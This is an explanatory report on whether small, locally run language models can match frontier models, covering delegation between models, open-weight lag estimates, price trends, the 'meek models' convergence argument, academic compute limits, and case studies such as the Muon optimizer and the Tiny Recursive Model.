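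However, passing on a random 30% of the actions gave 60%, and with 100 tasks the 9-point difference could be chance. Most of the gain therefore came from having a better model do some of the work, and it is unclear how much the filter added. The "cloud" model was also small enough to run on a laptop.

### Letting the large model stay in charge

Alternatively, the large model can divide up the work and give the small one only the easy parts, so the small model never has to judge whether a task is too hard for it. Narayan, Biderman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Minions* on questions about long financial, medical and scientific documents. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model running locally answered 44.4% correctly by itself, while GPT-4o, reading the whole document, answered 72.4% correctly at 23 cents a question.

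When GPT-4o and the small model exchanged messages, with only the small model reading the document, accuracy was 63.0%. The small model had trouble with multi-part instructions and long passages. The researchers then had GPT-4o write code that split the document into short pieces and gave the small model one simple instruction for each. Accuracy rose to 70.9%, at 4 cents a question.

The best recent evidence comes from *Delegent* (Gu and Lin, 2026). In its system, a frontier model, GPT-6.1-Sol, plans the task and writes the final code, while helper models search the code, run tests and report back. The paper also tested two small models on their own on 30 long tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark. Qwen3.8-27B solved 5 and the 2-billion-parameter MiniCPM5-2B solved none. Both did much better as helpers on 50 tasks.

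| Model doing the helper work | Told what to delegate? | Tasks solved, of 50 | Charge for GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | No | 29 | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | No | 28 | 55% |
| MiniCPM5-2B | No | 22 | 51% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | Yes | 34 | 60% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Yes | 29 | 33% |
| MiniCPM5-2B | Yes | 30 | 34% |

A 2-billion-parameter model that fits on a laptop thus helped cut the cost by two-thirds without reducing the number of solved tasks. Differences of a few tasks out of 50 could easily be chance, but the saving is too large for that. Part of the saving came from a short instruction telling GPT-6.1-Sol to delegate tedious work and take fewer steps. This instruction cut the cost to 60% of the original even when the helpers were also GPT-6.1-Sol, and replacing those helpers with a small model cut it to about a third. The instruction also mattered for quality, since without it the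 system with MiniCPM5-2B solved seven fewer tasks than GPT-6.1-Sol did alone.

Delegation saved more on longer tasks. When GPT-6.1-Sol alone would have needed fewer than 25 calls, delegation cut the typical cost only to about 60% of the cost without it, and it raised the cost on 11% of these tasks. When GPT-6.1-Sol alone would have needed more than 200 calls, delegation cut the typical cost to about a quarter.

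The main drawback is time. With Qwen3.8-27B on a single workstation graphics card, the median DeepSWE task took 38 minutes instead of 25. The saving doesn't depend on owning the hardware. Renting Qwen3.8-27B from a hosting company added about 10 cents per task, which brought the total to 38% of the original cost.

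## Will small models catch up with the best large ones?

Small models regularly reach scores that only the best large models could reach a year or so earlier. The large models improve in the meantime, so whether the gap closes depends on the measure. The gap should eventually shrink to almost nothing on a test with a maximum score, but it will probably keep growing when measured by the length of the tasks a model can finish.

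### How many months behind?

Researchers usually express the gap as a lag, the time between a frontier model first reaching a score and another model matching it. Published lags are easy to confuse because some cover models that run on consumer hardware and others cover all open-weight models. The best open-weight models are far too large for a personal device. Amazon's Ergo, for example, has 1.1 trillion parameters and would need 550 GB to store them at 4 bits each.

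In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI compared models that fit on one top gaming graphics card with the best models overall. With each parameter stored in 4 bits, the limit was 28 billion parameters on Nvidia's RTX 4090 and 40 billion on the later RTX 5090. The group fitted a trend line to the best scores in each category and measured the average time between the lines. The single-card models lagged by about 7 months on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, two tests of academic knowledge and reasoning, and by 6 months on Artificial Analysis' general index. The lag was 12 months on LM Arena, where people see two models' answers and vote for the better one.

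Most of the strongest models in that study had 14 to 33 billion parameters, too many for a phone. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, released in May 2025, would fit on one. In the same data, frontier models had matched its GPQA Diamond score 8.5 months earlier and its MMLU-Pro score 12.5 months earlier.

A newer model suggests that the lag on consumer hardware has not shrunk. In February 2026, Alibaba released Qwen3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model small enough to run on a gaming graphics card. It scored 145 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 had passed that level in April 2025, so the lag was at least ten months. This is only one model, and its score has an uncertainty range of 141 to 151, so the true lag could be several months shorter or longer.

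*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open-weight model that a more expensive consumer device, a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory, could run at five tokens a second or more. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the best score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 to 47, while the laptop's memory limit stayed the same and its memory bandwidth grew by only about half. The model that scored 47 has 284 billion parameters, many of them compressed to about 2 bits each on the laptop, but a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that takes up 15 GB scored 46. These scores come from uncompressed versions, and the article estimates that a 4-bit copy loses one to three points. The article describes the trend as a doubling every 10.7 months and projects a score of about 75 by May 2027, but doubling at that rate would give 102, which is above the index's maximum of 100.

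Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, whatever their size, were an average of four months behind the frontier between January and May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the frontier was not clearly better, allowing for uncertainty in both scores. When it required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the lag was six months. In December, Raschka (2026) reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

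The lag varies by skill. On hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that in July 2026 GLM-5.2 matched closed models that were four months older on short tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests, but it fits the pattern of weaker models struggling more on long tasks. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured its successor, GLM-5.3, in October. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a result on another skill, reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

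| Models compared with the frontier | Skill | Date | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit on one gaming card | General | August 2025 | 6 to 12 months | Epoch AI |
| Qwen3.5 Flash (fits on one gaming card) | General | February 2026 | At least 10 months | Calculated from Epoch AI scores |
| Open-weight, any size | General | January–May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight, any size | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
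| Open-weight, any size | Furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight, any size | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Open-weight, any size | General | December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |

It is not clear that the lag for open-weight models is falling. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that it halves with each new kind of model. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match the first closed reasoning model and about five to match Claude Opus 4.5, which Cloutier and colleagues treat as the start of the agent era. But these figures measure the time to match the first model of each era, and closed models have improved by then. Raschka's figures for the lag at release show no steady trend. The lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, and 95 and 175 for Kimi K3 and Ergo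 in 2026.

Forecasts for gaming cards are less optimistic than the measured lags. In *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk to software engineers, Osman (2026) expected that in roughly 18 months a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the frontier on AISI's short tasks, so the forecast implies a lag of nearly two years.

### Why test scores can flatter small models

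Developers can train a model on problems that closely resemble a public test, which raises its score without making it much better at anything else. Cloutier and colleagues describe how developers do this for agent tests by building practice environments that imitate the test and running reinforcement learning in them. Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on the group's own mix of tests, but the group still prefers Fable 5 for daily work, partly because Anthropic's software around it is better.

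Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see. In its consumer-hardware study, it also warns that developers of small open models are more likely to optimize them for specific benchmarks. This tuning probably distorts comparisons more for small models, because a model with few parameters can't be good at everything and may lose skills the benchmark doesn't measure.

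One of the smallest models in Epoch AI's data, Tencent's 4-billion-parameter Hunyuan, scored 61% on GPQA Diamond in August 2025, slightly above the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (60%). But it scored only 52% on MMLU-Pro, where Claude scored 77%. It was 11 months behind the frontier on GPQA Diamond and at least 17 months behind on MMLU-Pro. Tuning may explain the difference, or MMLU-Pro may require more factual knowledge, which a 4-billion-parameter model has little room to store. Either way, a single benchmark can make a small model look much closer to the frontier than it is. In the phone benchmark, for example, Qwen3.5 9B equalled the February 2025 score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, even though small models are weak at recalling facts.

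### The falling price of a fixed score

Price is another measure of how fast a capability spreads. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. Since 2023 that price has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3-mini. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question with GPT-5.6 Luna.

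How fast the price of a given level of AI performance falls depends on the task and on how long ago that level was first reached. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year for game-playing and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. The price of reaching a given score fell at a rate of 75-fold a year when the score was new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors match it. If so, some of the early drop reflects shrinking profit margins rather than greater efficiency. An earlier study by Epoch AI found rates from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

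Matching an older model is much cheaper than being first. AISI compared DeepSeek V4-Pro with Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier and had similar hacking skills. On tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek cost 28 cents a task at list prices and Claude cost $12.50. Both models run in data centres, so the comparison doesn't prove that the same ability fits on a phone. DeepSeek's low price also weakens the cost argument for running a model locally.

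### The argument that cheap models will converge

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the gap should close in the long run even if rich companies keep spending more. A "meek" model is one whose developer has a small, fixed budget. They start from a scaling law for pretraining loss:

loss = *A* × *C*^(−*α*) + *L*₀

*C* is the effective compute used in training, and *L*₀ is a floor, the loss from the part of text that no model can predict. They use *A* = 1,070, *α* = 0.155 and *L*₀ = 1.7. Because *α* is small, each tenfold increase in compute removes only about 30% of the loss above the floor.

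Two developers each start with $1,000, which buys about 10²⁰ operations. Better chips give both of them 1.4 times as much computation per dollar every year. Better algorithms make each operation worth 2.8 times as much, and the argument assumes that both developers get these too. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.92-fold a year without any extra spending. The rich developer also spends 3.57 times as much each year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. After *t* years the difference between their losses is

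gap = *A* × *C*₀^(−*α*) × (3.92^(−*αt*) − 14^(−*αt*))

where *C*₀ is the starting compute. With these numbers *A* × *C*₀^(−*α*) is 0.85. The gap is zero at the start, when the two models are identical, and it approaches zero again as both terms in the brackets vanish. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak:

*t* = ln(ln 14 ÷ ln 3.92) ÷ (*α* × ln 3.57) = 0.658 ÷ 0.197 ≈ 3.3 years

| Years | Rich developer's spending, as a multiple of the meek one's | Meek model's loss | Rich model's loss | Gap |
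|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 2 | 13 | 2.26 | 2.08 | 0.18 |
| 3.3 | 70 | 2.12 | 1.92 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 580 | 1.99 | 1.81 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |

The gap shrinks after 3.3 years because the rich model has less loss left to remove. Each year it still cuts its excess over the floor by about 34%, while the meek model cuts its own by 19%, but by then the meek model's excess is so much larger that its 19% cut removes more loss. By year ten, the rich developer is spending 340,000 times as much for an advantage less than half its peak size.

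The years to the peak are counted from when the small budget could last pay for a frontier model. For $1,000, Gundlach and colleagues put that date in 2017. For the $25,000 to $50,000 that GPT-2 cost in 2019, the peak falls in the early to mid-2020s. The timing is sensitive to *α*. With an older scaling law, where *α* = 0.057, the same formula gives a peak at about nine years (the paper gives about ten).

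Gundlach and colleagues make a stronger claim for people who rent models at a fixed price per token. The slowest price decline in Epoch AI's earlier study was ninefold a year, which they take to mean that the same money runs a model nine times larger each year. A well-trained model that is nine times larger takes about 81 times the training compute, because it also needs nine times the data. That is faster than even the rich developer's 14-fold growth in training compute, so a renter can soon afford the largest model there is. This doesn't apply to phones, whose memory grows far less than ninefold a year.

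The paper's data supports the claim about renting models better than the claim about training them. On MMLU-Pro, models costing 50 cents to $1 per million tokens had nearly caught up with the best model at any price. When Gundlach and colleagues used parameter counts as a proxy for training budgets, the gap looked constant or slightly wider. They expected the gap to peak around 2027 for 7-billion-parameter models, because models of that size were state of the art in 2023. That start date looks too late, since GPT-3 already had 175 billion parameters in 2020. With a start date around 2019, the gap should already have been shrinking when they wrote, and a constant gap would be evidence against their model.

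The models can also remain easy to tell apart as the loss gap shrinks. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much ordinary text an ideal observer would need, on average, to identify the better predictor with 95% confidence. The answer is about 2.65 ÷ gap tokens, or 13 tokens when the gap peaks and 30 tokens, a sentence or two, in year ten. The researchers also fitted a curve that converts loss into scores on MMLU, an older general-knowledge test. When a task required several correct answers in a row, the large model's advantage lasted longer.

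### Doubts about the argument

Gundlach and colleagues are uncertain whether their model holds for newer kinds of training. The scaling law describes how well a model imitates a fixed body of human text. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which other models generate, can teach skills that the text doesn't contain, so the richer developer's advantage may never run out. These methods have since become a standard part of training, even for a model as small as LFM3. Two models with nearly the same average loss can also differ greatly in one ability. For example, a model has to learn the rules of elementary arithmetic to predict the arithmetic in web text, but there is so little of it that failing to learn them barely raises the average loss.

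They also worry about competition. A rival with more compute can look for situations that are new to the weaker model, and small differences in ability can decide who wins, as in a sprint. The stronger side's advantage might then keep growing, though returns may diminish again if both sides approach perfect play.

Cloutier and colleagues describe a pattern that fits these doubts. In their account, the gap reopens each time a leading lab finds a new way of training, as OpenAI did with reasoning models in September 2024, and narrows as other developers copy the method. A formula with smooth growth rates does not capture these jumps.

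The argument also assumes that the developer's budget is fixed, but on a phone the model's size is fixed instead. Part of a model's loss depends on its number of parameters and can't be removed by longer training, so a model that can't grow has a higher minimum loss than a larger one. Better training has raised science scores at a fixed size but has hardly improved factual recall. A 4-billion-parameter model may well catch up with the best large models on high-school mathematics but never on obscure facts.

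### Why the choice of measure matters

In a follow-up, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, ask when the same reasoning holds for measures other than loss. Their co-authors include all three authors of the original paper. They consider any score *P*(*C*) that never falls as compute grows, and call it a meek measure if the gap between two developers whose compute grows at different exponential rates eventually disappears:

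*P*(*bᵗC*₀) − *P*(*aᵗC*₀) → 0 as *t* → ∞, for all *b* > *a* > 1

Any score with an upper limit passes this test. A score that never falls as compute grows and can't exceed a limit must approach some fixed value. Both developers' compute grows without end, so their scores approach the same value, though the developer with less compute takes longer.

If a score has no upper limit, then under a mild condition on how smoothly it grows, the gap between the two developers closes only if the score grows more slowly than log log *C*, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. After many years the logarithms of the two developers' compute are close to *t* ln *b* and *t* ln *a*, so their ratio is nearly constant, and taking the logarithm again turns that constant ratio into a constant difference. With the growth rates above, a score equal to ln ln *C* would leave a permanent gap of ln(ln 14 ÷ ln 3.92),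 or 0.66. Almost no useful score grows more slowly than this. Going from 10²⁰ to 10²⁶ operations, a million times as many, raises ln ln *C* only from 3.8 to 4.1. In practice, then, whether the gap closes usually depends on whether the score has an upper limit.

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants as much of it as possible to be correct. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so as models improve, this engineer will notice less and less difference between an expensive model and a cheap one. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task at an acceptable risk of failure, and will keep benefiting from the largest model because tasks can always be longer.

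If an answer is *T* tokens long and a model's loss is *ℓ* above the floor, the chance that every token is right is roughly *e*^(−*ℓT*), so the error rate is about *ℓT* when it is small. Halving the error rate therefore means halving *ℓ*, which takes 2^(1/*α*) times the effective compute, where *α* is the scaling exponent. For *α* = 0.155, that is about 88 times (Fogelson and colleagues say roughly 90). Cutting errors from 5% to 1% would take about 32,000 times the effective compute.

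In the simple case where every step has to succeed, the number of steps a model has a 50% chance of completing is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step. The table applies the growth rates from the meek-models paper to two models that both start at an illustrative 98% success rate per step.

| Years | Success per step, fixed budget | Success per step, growing budget | Difference | Steps at even odds, fixed budget | Steps at even odds, growing budget |
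|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.00% | 98.00% | 0 | 34 | 34 |
| 3.3 | 99.01% | 99.49% | 0.48 points | 70 | 135 |
| 10 | 99.76% | 99.97% | 0.21 points | 288 | 2,070 |

The engineer who checks every step would see the difference between the models peak and then halve, while the one who delegates long tasks would see the larger model go from no advantage to finishing tasks seven times as long. Real agents can notice and repair mistakes, so the step counts mean little. Fogelson and colleagues do a similar calculation, starting from GPT-4, with published estimates of how long a task AI models can complete. They describe their results as stylized estimates, not forecasts.

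The 90-fold figure also applies to only one way of making models more reliable, which is pretraining with more effective compute. Reinforcement learning on a particular kind of task may reduce errors on those tasks with much less compute, as the extra terminal training did for Tmax-9B.

Fogelson and colleagues also note that a gap that eventually closes may widen first, and that companies can slow developers with smaller budgets by keeping their algorithms secret. The gap still closes in the long run as long as some shared progress continues, but that could take a very long time. On the other hand, the difference in spending will stop growing if AI companies' revenue can't pay for ever larger training runs.

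### Which uses reach "good enough"

A small model can be good enough for a job with a fixed standard once it meets that standard on the user's hardware. Chess, an example used by Fogelson and colleagues, is the clearest case. Stronger engines keep appearing, but a cheap phone can already beat the world champion, so someone who only wants a strong opponent has no reason to pay for more. Small models are close to this point in sorting requests into categories, extracting named relations from text and solving high-school mathematics problems. Controlling household devices may follow, but the standard there has to include doing nothing when the requested device doesn't exist, which small models still get wrong.

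Some harmful uses also require only a fixed level of ability. An attacker who only needs a model that can reliably exploit a known software flaw gains little from a better one. Fogelson and colleagues point out that in such cases, restrictions on chips would delay a rival's access to the capability but not prevent it. AISI concludes that defenders have a few months to prepare before an ability that closed models have today becomes available without the same safeguards.

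The largest models remain valuable where completing longer tasks or making fewer mistakes is worth more money. Examples include writing a whole program without supervision and research on problems that no model has solved. They also remain valuable for jobs where one error in ten thousand is expensive, because they will continue to make fewer errors than small models. Large models also have an advantage on questions about obscure facts, although a small model with a good search system needs to store fewer facts itself.

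In a contest, even a small advantage can be enough to win. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a government contract that goes to whichever model performs best. Even if a small model had nearly caught up, the frontier model would still win every time. Work that once needed only an adequate model can also become competitive. A small software company may find that a model on its own machines writes adequate code, and still lose customers to a competitor whose model finishes whole projects overnight.

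## What have small teams achieved with cheap experiments?

Small models may matter to research even if they never catch up with large ones, because a small team can afford to experiment on them. The argument that this lets small teams compete with large labs has four premises:

1. Experiments on small models are cheap enough to run in large numbers.
2. Researchers can find useful ideas that way.
3. What they find also holds for large models.
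4. The small team gains from the discovery.

Published research gives fairly direct evidence of what small teams have discovered and how much their experiments cost. Whether the findings carry over to large models, and who profits from them, are separate questions.

"Compete" is also ambiguous. A small team might try to

- match frontier models in general
- match them on one narrow task
- produce ideas that large labs adopt
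- do scientific work on how models behave and why

Competing with a large model on a narrow task takes far less compute than building a rival to it. Christou and Tsoumakas fine-tuned a half-billion-parameter model that outscored GPT-5.4 at relation extraction, but that brought them no closer to building a model that could match GPT-5.4 across tasks.

### What academics have to work with

Universities have largely stopped building leading AI models. They produced most notable models until about 2014, but *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that companies made nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024 and that Epoch AI found none from academia. The compute used to train notable models doubles about every five months, and no university budget grows that fast.

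In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) asked 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions what computing hardware they could use for a single project. The typical respondent had four graphics cards for days at a time. The better equipped had four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. About 85% had no money for cloud computing, and one respondent sometimes waited two to three days for cards to become available. Only 17% pretrained their own models, all with fewer than 1 billion parameters. The team recruited respondents by word of mouth, on Twitter and on Slack, so the percentages are a rough guide.

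The team then measured how long such hardware would take to train Pythia, a family of open models that the nonprofit EleutherAI built for research. EleutherAI trained every size on about 300 billion tokens, far more than a small model needs. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter, and the last column below scales the team's times down to that amount. All the times are for four of Nvidia's A100 data-centre cards.

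| Parameters | One run on 300 billion tokens | One run at 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 3 days | under an hour |
| 410 million | 12 days | 8 hours |
| 1 billion | 18 days | just over a day |
| 2.8 billion | 71 days | 13 days |
| 6.9 billion | 170 days | 78 days |

Experiments are quick up to about 1 billion parameters. A student with four A100s could compare hundreds of versions of a 160-million-parameter model in a month, but at 7 billion parameters a single run takes most of a term. A machine with four A100s costs about $85,000. A $4,000 desktop with two RTX 3090 gaming cards needs 109 days for a run that takes the A100 machine 18 days.

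Shared national computers help some researchers. In the United States, a pilot of a national AI research resource supported about 900 teams and educators in its first two and a half years. But Allen and Taufer note that the most research-intensive universities supplied about 71% of users of shared academic computers in the US between 2014 and 2023.

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers about 5,900 papers that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. Among the roughly 17% of papers that reported how many graphics cards they used, the median was four and the mean was 46, presumably because a few used thousands.

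Teams with more compute tend to get somewhat more recognition. Citations were modestly correlated with the number of cards and more strongly with total computing speed. At ICLR, the one conference that publishes its rejections, rejected papers used less compute on average than accepted ones, but the two distributions were very similar. Hao and colleagues point out that well-equipped institutions also have reputations and networks, which could explain part of these correlations. A team with four cards can evidently get its work published and cited, but publication and citations are weak evidence that an idea is useful.

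### What past innovations cost

Some of the most important methods that large labs use were first tested in experiments that took very little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in pretraining Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much compute went into the experiments in each original paper. The experiments behind the transformer, the design that nearly all language models use, took 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight graphics cards.

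Barnett asked whether governments could slow AI progress by limiting compute. About half of the 36 innovations would have fitted under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half under a cap of eight H100s. The GPT-2 cap is about 2 × 10²¹ operations, roughly what the 1-billion-parameter Pythia run takes, so about half of the innovations needed no more than about 18 days on four A100s.

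That makes the position of small teams look better than it is, because the two caps let through different innovations. Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of operations, since they only compute the same result more efficiently, but researchers needed large clusters to test most of them. ZeRO, for example, splits a model's training data structures across many cards, and its experiments used the equivalent of about 50 H100s. By the figures in Barnett's table, 12 to 14 of the 36 fit under both caps. At least eight used no more computing speed than four A100s provide, including the transformer, AdamW (long the standard method for adjusting a model's parameters) and the most common way of splitting text into tokens. The table lists seven of the 36 as academic work.

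The innovations that used little compute also come mostly from the earlier years. Compute per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, and none of the eight innovations from 2024 fits under the GPT-2 cap. Their median was about 1.2 × 10²³ operations, equivalent to running four A100s at full speed for three years. The sample partly explains this, because seven of the eight came from Meta or DeepSeek, and developers tend to adopt and cite their own work. Researchers with plenty of compute also use more than they need, so Barnett's figures don't show the minimum each idea required.

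The larger gap in the data is failed experiments. Barnett counts only what the published papers report, and a researcher may try many ideas before one works. The cost that matters is

cost per useful idea = cost of one test ÷ share of ideas that work

If one idea in 20 works, finding it takes 20 times as much computing as testing it alone. Nobody has measured the success rate behind the 36 innovations. Hao and colleagues provide a hint. They found that 46% of the authors they could check had used more graphics cards than their papers stated, and some explained that the extra cards had gone on experiments they left out. Barnett also leaves out later work that confirmed an idea at larger scale.

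### Muon, from a speed contest to a trillion parameters

Muon is the clearest recent case of an idea that came out of cheap experiments and that large developers adopted. It is an optimizer, the rule that turns the results of each training step into adjustments to the parameters. AdamW scales the adjustment to each parameter separately, whereas Muon treats a whole matrix of weights at once:

*M* ← *μM* + *G*

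*O* = (*MM*ᵀ)^(−1/2) *M*

*W* ← *W* − *ηO*

Here *W* is the matrix of weights, *G* is the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), *M* is a running total of recent gradients, *μ* is usually 0.95 and *η* is the learning rate. Any matrix is a combination of separate directions, each with a strength. In ordinary training, a few strong directions dominate each adjustment to the weights. The middle line sets the strength of every direction to 1, so the model also learns from the weak ones.

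Computing that line exactly would be slow. Muon instead puts the strengths through a polynomial five times, using only matrix multiplication:

*f*(*x*) = 3.4445*x* − 4.7750*x*³ + 2.0315*x*⁵

A direction that starts with strength 0.1 goes to 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and finally 0.71, while one that starts at 0.01 ends at 0.70, so the tenfold difference almost vanishes. The results are only near 1, but in practice that doesn't matter.

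Keller Jordan and a few collaborators developed the Muon optimizer in 2024 through the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a GPT-2-sized model with 124 million parameters to a fixed loss in the shortest time on eight H100s. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) report in *Muon* that the optimizer made the record run 1.35 times faster, and that a larger run then matched the performance of GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, for $175.

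That larger run took ten hours on eight H100s, so its cost works out at $2.19 per card per hour. At this price, the contest's original 45-minute run costs $13. Jordan's *modded nanogpt* describes a three-minute version that costs 88 cents, so a thousand attempts would cost less than $900. The developer varunneal reports a later record of about 2.2 minutes.

The contest also gave outsiders a reason to trust the result. A researcher who compares a new method with AdamW may not bother to choose good settings for AdamW. In the speedrun, anyone who could make AdamW as efficient as Muon could have taken the record by switching back, but the next 12 records, set by seven different people, all used Muon. A British group had tried something very similar to Muon in 2022, but reported that it lost to a well-tuned standard method, and few people noticed.

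Muon needed changes before it worked on large models. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Moonshot AI found that its advantage shrank as they trained larger models on more text. The weights kept growing until the 16-bit number format could no longer store them precisely. The team fixed this with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

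They also found that the size of Muon's weight adjustments depended on the shape of the matrix. In a matrix with *A* rows and a larger number *B* of columns, the adjustment has *A* directions of strength 1, so the squares of its *A* × *B* entries add up to *A*, and a typical entry is 1/√*B*. Weights in a matrix with 4,096 columns would therefore typically get adjustments half as large as those in one with 1,024. Multiplying the adjustments by √*B* removes this difference. With both changes, the team trained Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model.

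The next problem appeared in a test run with 53 billion parameters. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's report on its trillion-parameter model, describes how the attention scores, which determine how much each token draws on the others, rose past 1,000. Scores that high usually make training unstable. Moonshot's remedy, QK-Clip, checks the largest score after each training step and, if it exceeds 100, scales down the weights that produce it. Moonshot then trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in loss.

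Other developers have also adopted Muon. DeepSeek lists it among the main features of its V4 models, the largest of which has 1.6 trillion parameters. The remedy, QK-Clip, can cause problems too. *Motif 3* (2026), another developer's report, describes early tests in which QK-Clip shrank some weights faster than training could restore them, until they approached zero.

The path from the contest to Kimi K2 took less than a year, and a university could have done part of the work. Liu and colleagues tested weight decay by training an 800-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, which four A100s could finish in about five days at full speed. But a team with four A100s could not have discovered a problem that appeared only at 53 billion parameters.

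### A twofold speed-up that shrank

Liu and colleagues estimate that Muon needs about 52% of AdamW's compute to reach the same performance. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports a much smaller saving, 10% to 15% of the training tokens, for models of 100 million to 4 billion parameters.

Claims of a twofold gain have a poor record in this field. At least seven other optimizers were claimed to be twice as fast as AdamW. One of the best known is Sophia, which Stanford researchers tested on small language models and published in 2023. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) checked ten alternatives to AdamW, including Sophia and Muon. Three of its four authors had worked on Sophia.

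Several of these papers used a weak baseline, AdamW trained with a recipe from GPT-3, including its learning rate. Wen and colleagues found that changing the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model. A new optimizer could therefore look twice as fast as AdamW only because its inventors had tuned it but not AdamW. Using AdamW's settings for the new optimizer isn't fair either, since even similar optimizers can need very different settings. Lion, for example, worked best with about six times AdamW's weight decay.

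Wen and colleagues tuned each optimizer separately, one setting at a time, until no further change helped. None was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Optimizers that adjust each parameter separately were mostly close to AdamW in speed. Those that work on whole matrices, including Muon, were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on models with 130 million parameters, but about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. The rankings could also change late in training, so researchers who stop runs early to save money could pick the wrong optimizer.

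A small team's hardware can bias its results too. Another group's benchmark at about the same time ranked an optimizer called MARS above Muon. Wen and colleagues think the main reason is that the other group, which used one to eight H100 GPUs, processed far fewer tokens per step, and MARS is designed to cope with the noisier gradients that result.

Wen and colleagues still found a gain from Muon, but a smaller one than Moonshot had estimated. Moonshot compared the two optimizers only at about 20 tokens per parameter, while Wen and colleagues went up to eight times that, which may explain part of the difference. A follow-up, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), again measured a gain of about 10% for Muon with weight decay at 1.2 billion parameters. It measured a gain of 20% to 30% for a version that holds the size of the weight matrices fixed, and that advantage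 grew with longer training. A 10% gain is still valuable on a training run that costs $100 million.

The re-evaluation is also small-scale science that matters to large labs. Wen and colleagues ran it on hardware equivalent to about 12 H100s, which is more than most academics have but far less than a company uses to train a frontier model.

### A puzzle solver with seven million parameters

The Tiny Recursive Model matches frontier models on a narrow task. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, of Samsung's AI lab in Montreal, released it in October 2025. It has only 7 million parameters and solves grid puzzles such as Sudoku, mazes and ARC-AGI, a test in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

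The model keeps a draft answer and a scratchpad, both lists of numbers, instead of writing out reasoning in words. In each round, the model updates the scratchpad several times, using the puzzle, the draft and the scratchpad's previous contents, and then revises the draft. Training scores the draft after each of up to 16 rounds, so the network learns to improve a poor answer. The model reuses the same two layers many times, whereas a larger model has many layers.

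Jolicoeur-Martineau reported 45% on the first version of ARC-AGI and 8% on the harder second version, above OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, measured 40% and 6%. Training took two to three days on four H100s, or about $420 to $630 at the price paid for the Muon run. A university group with the typical four cards could have done the same work, although Jolicoeur-Martineau did it at Samsung, a large company.

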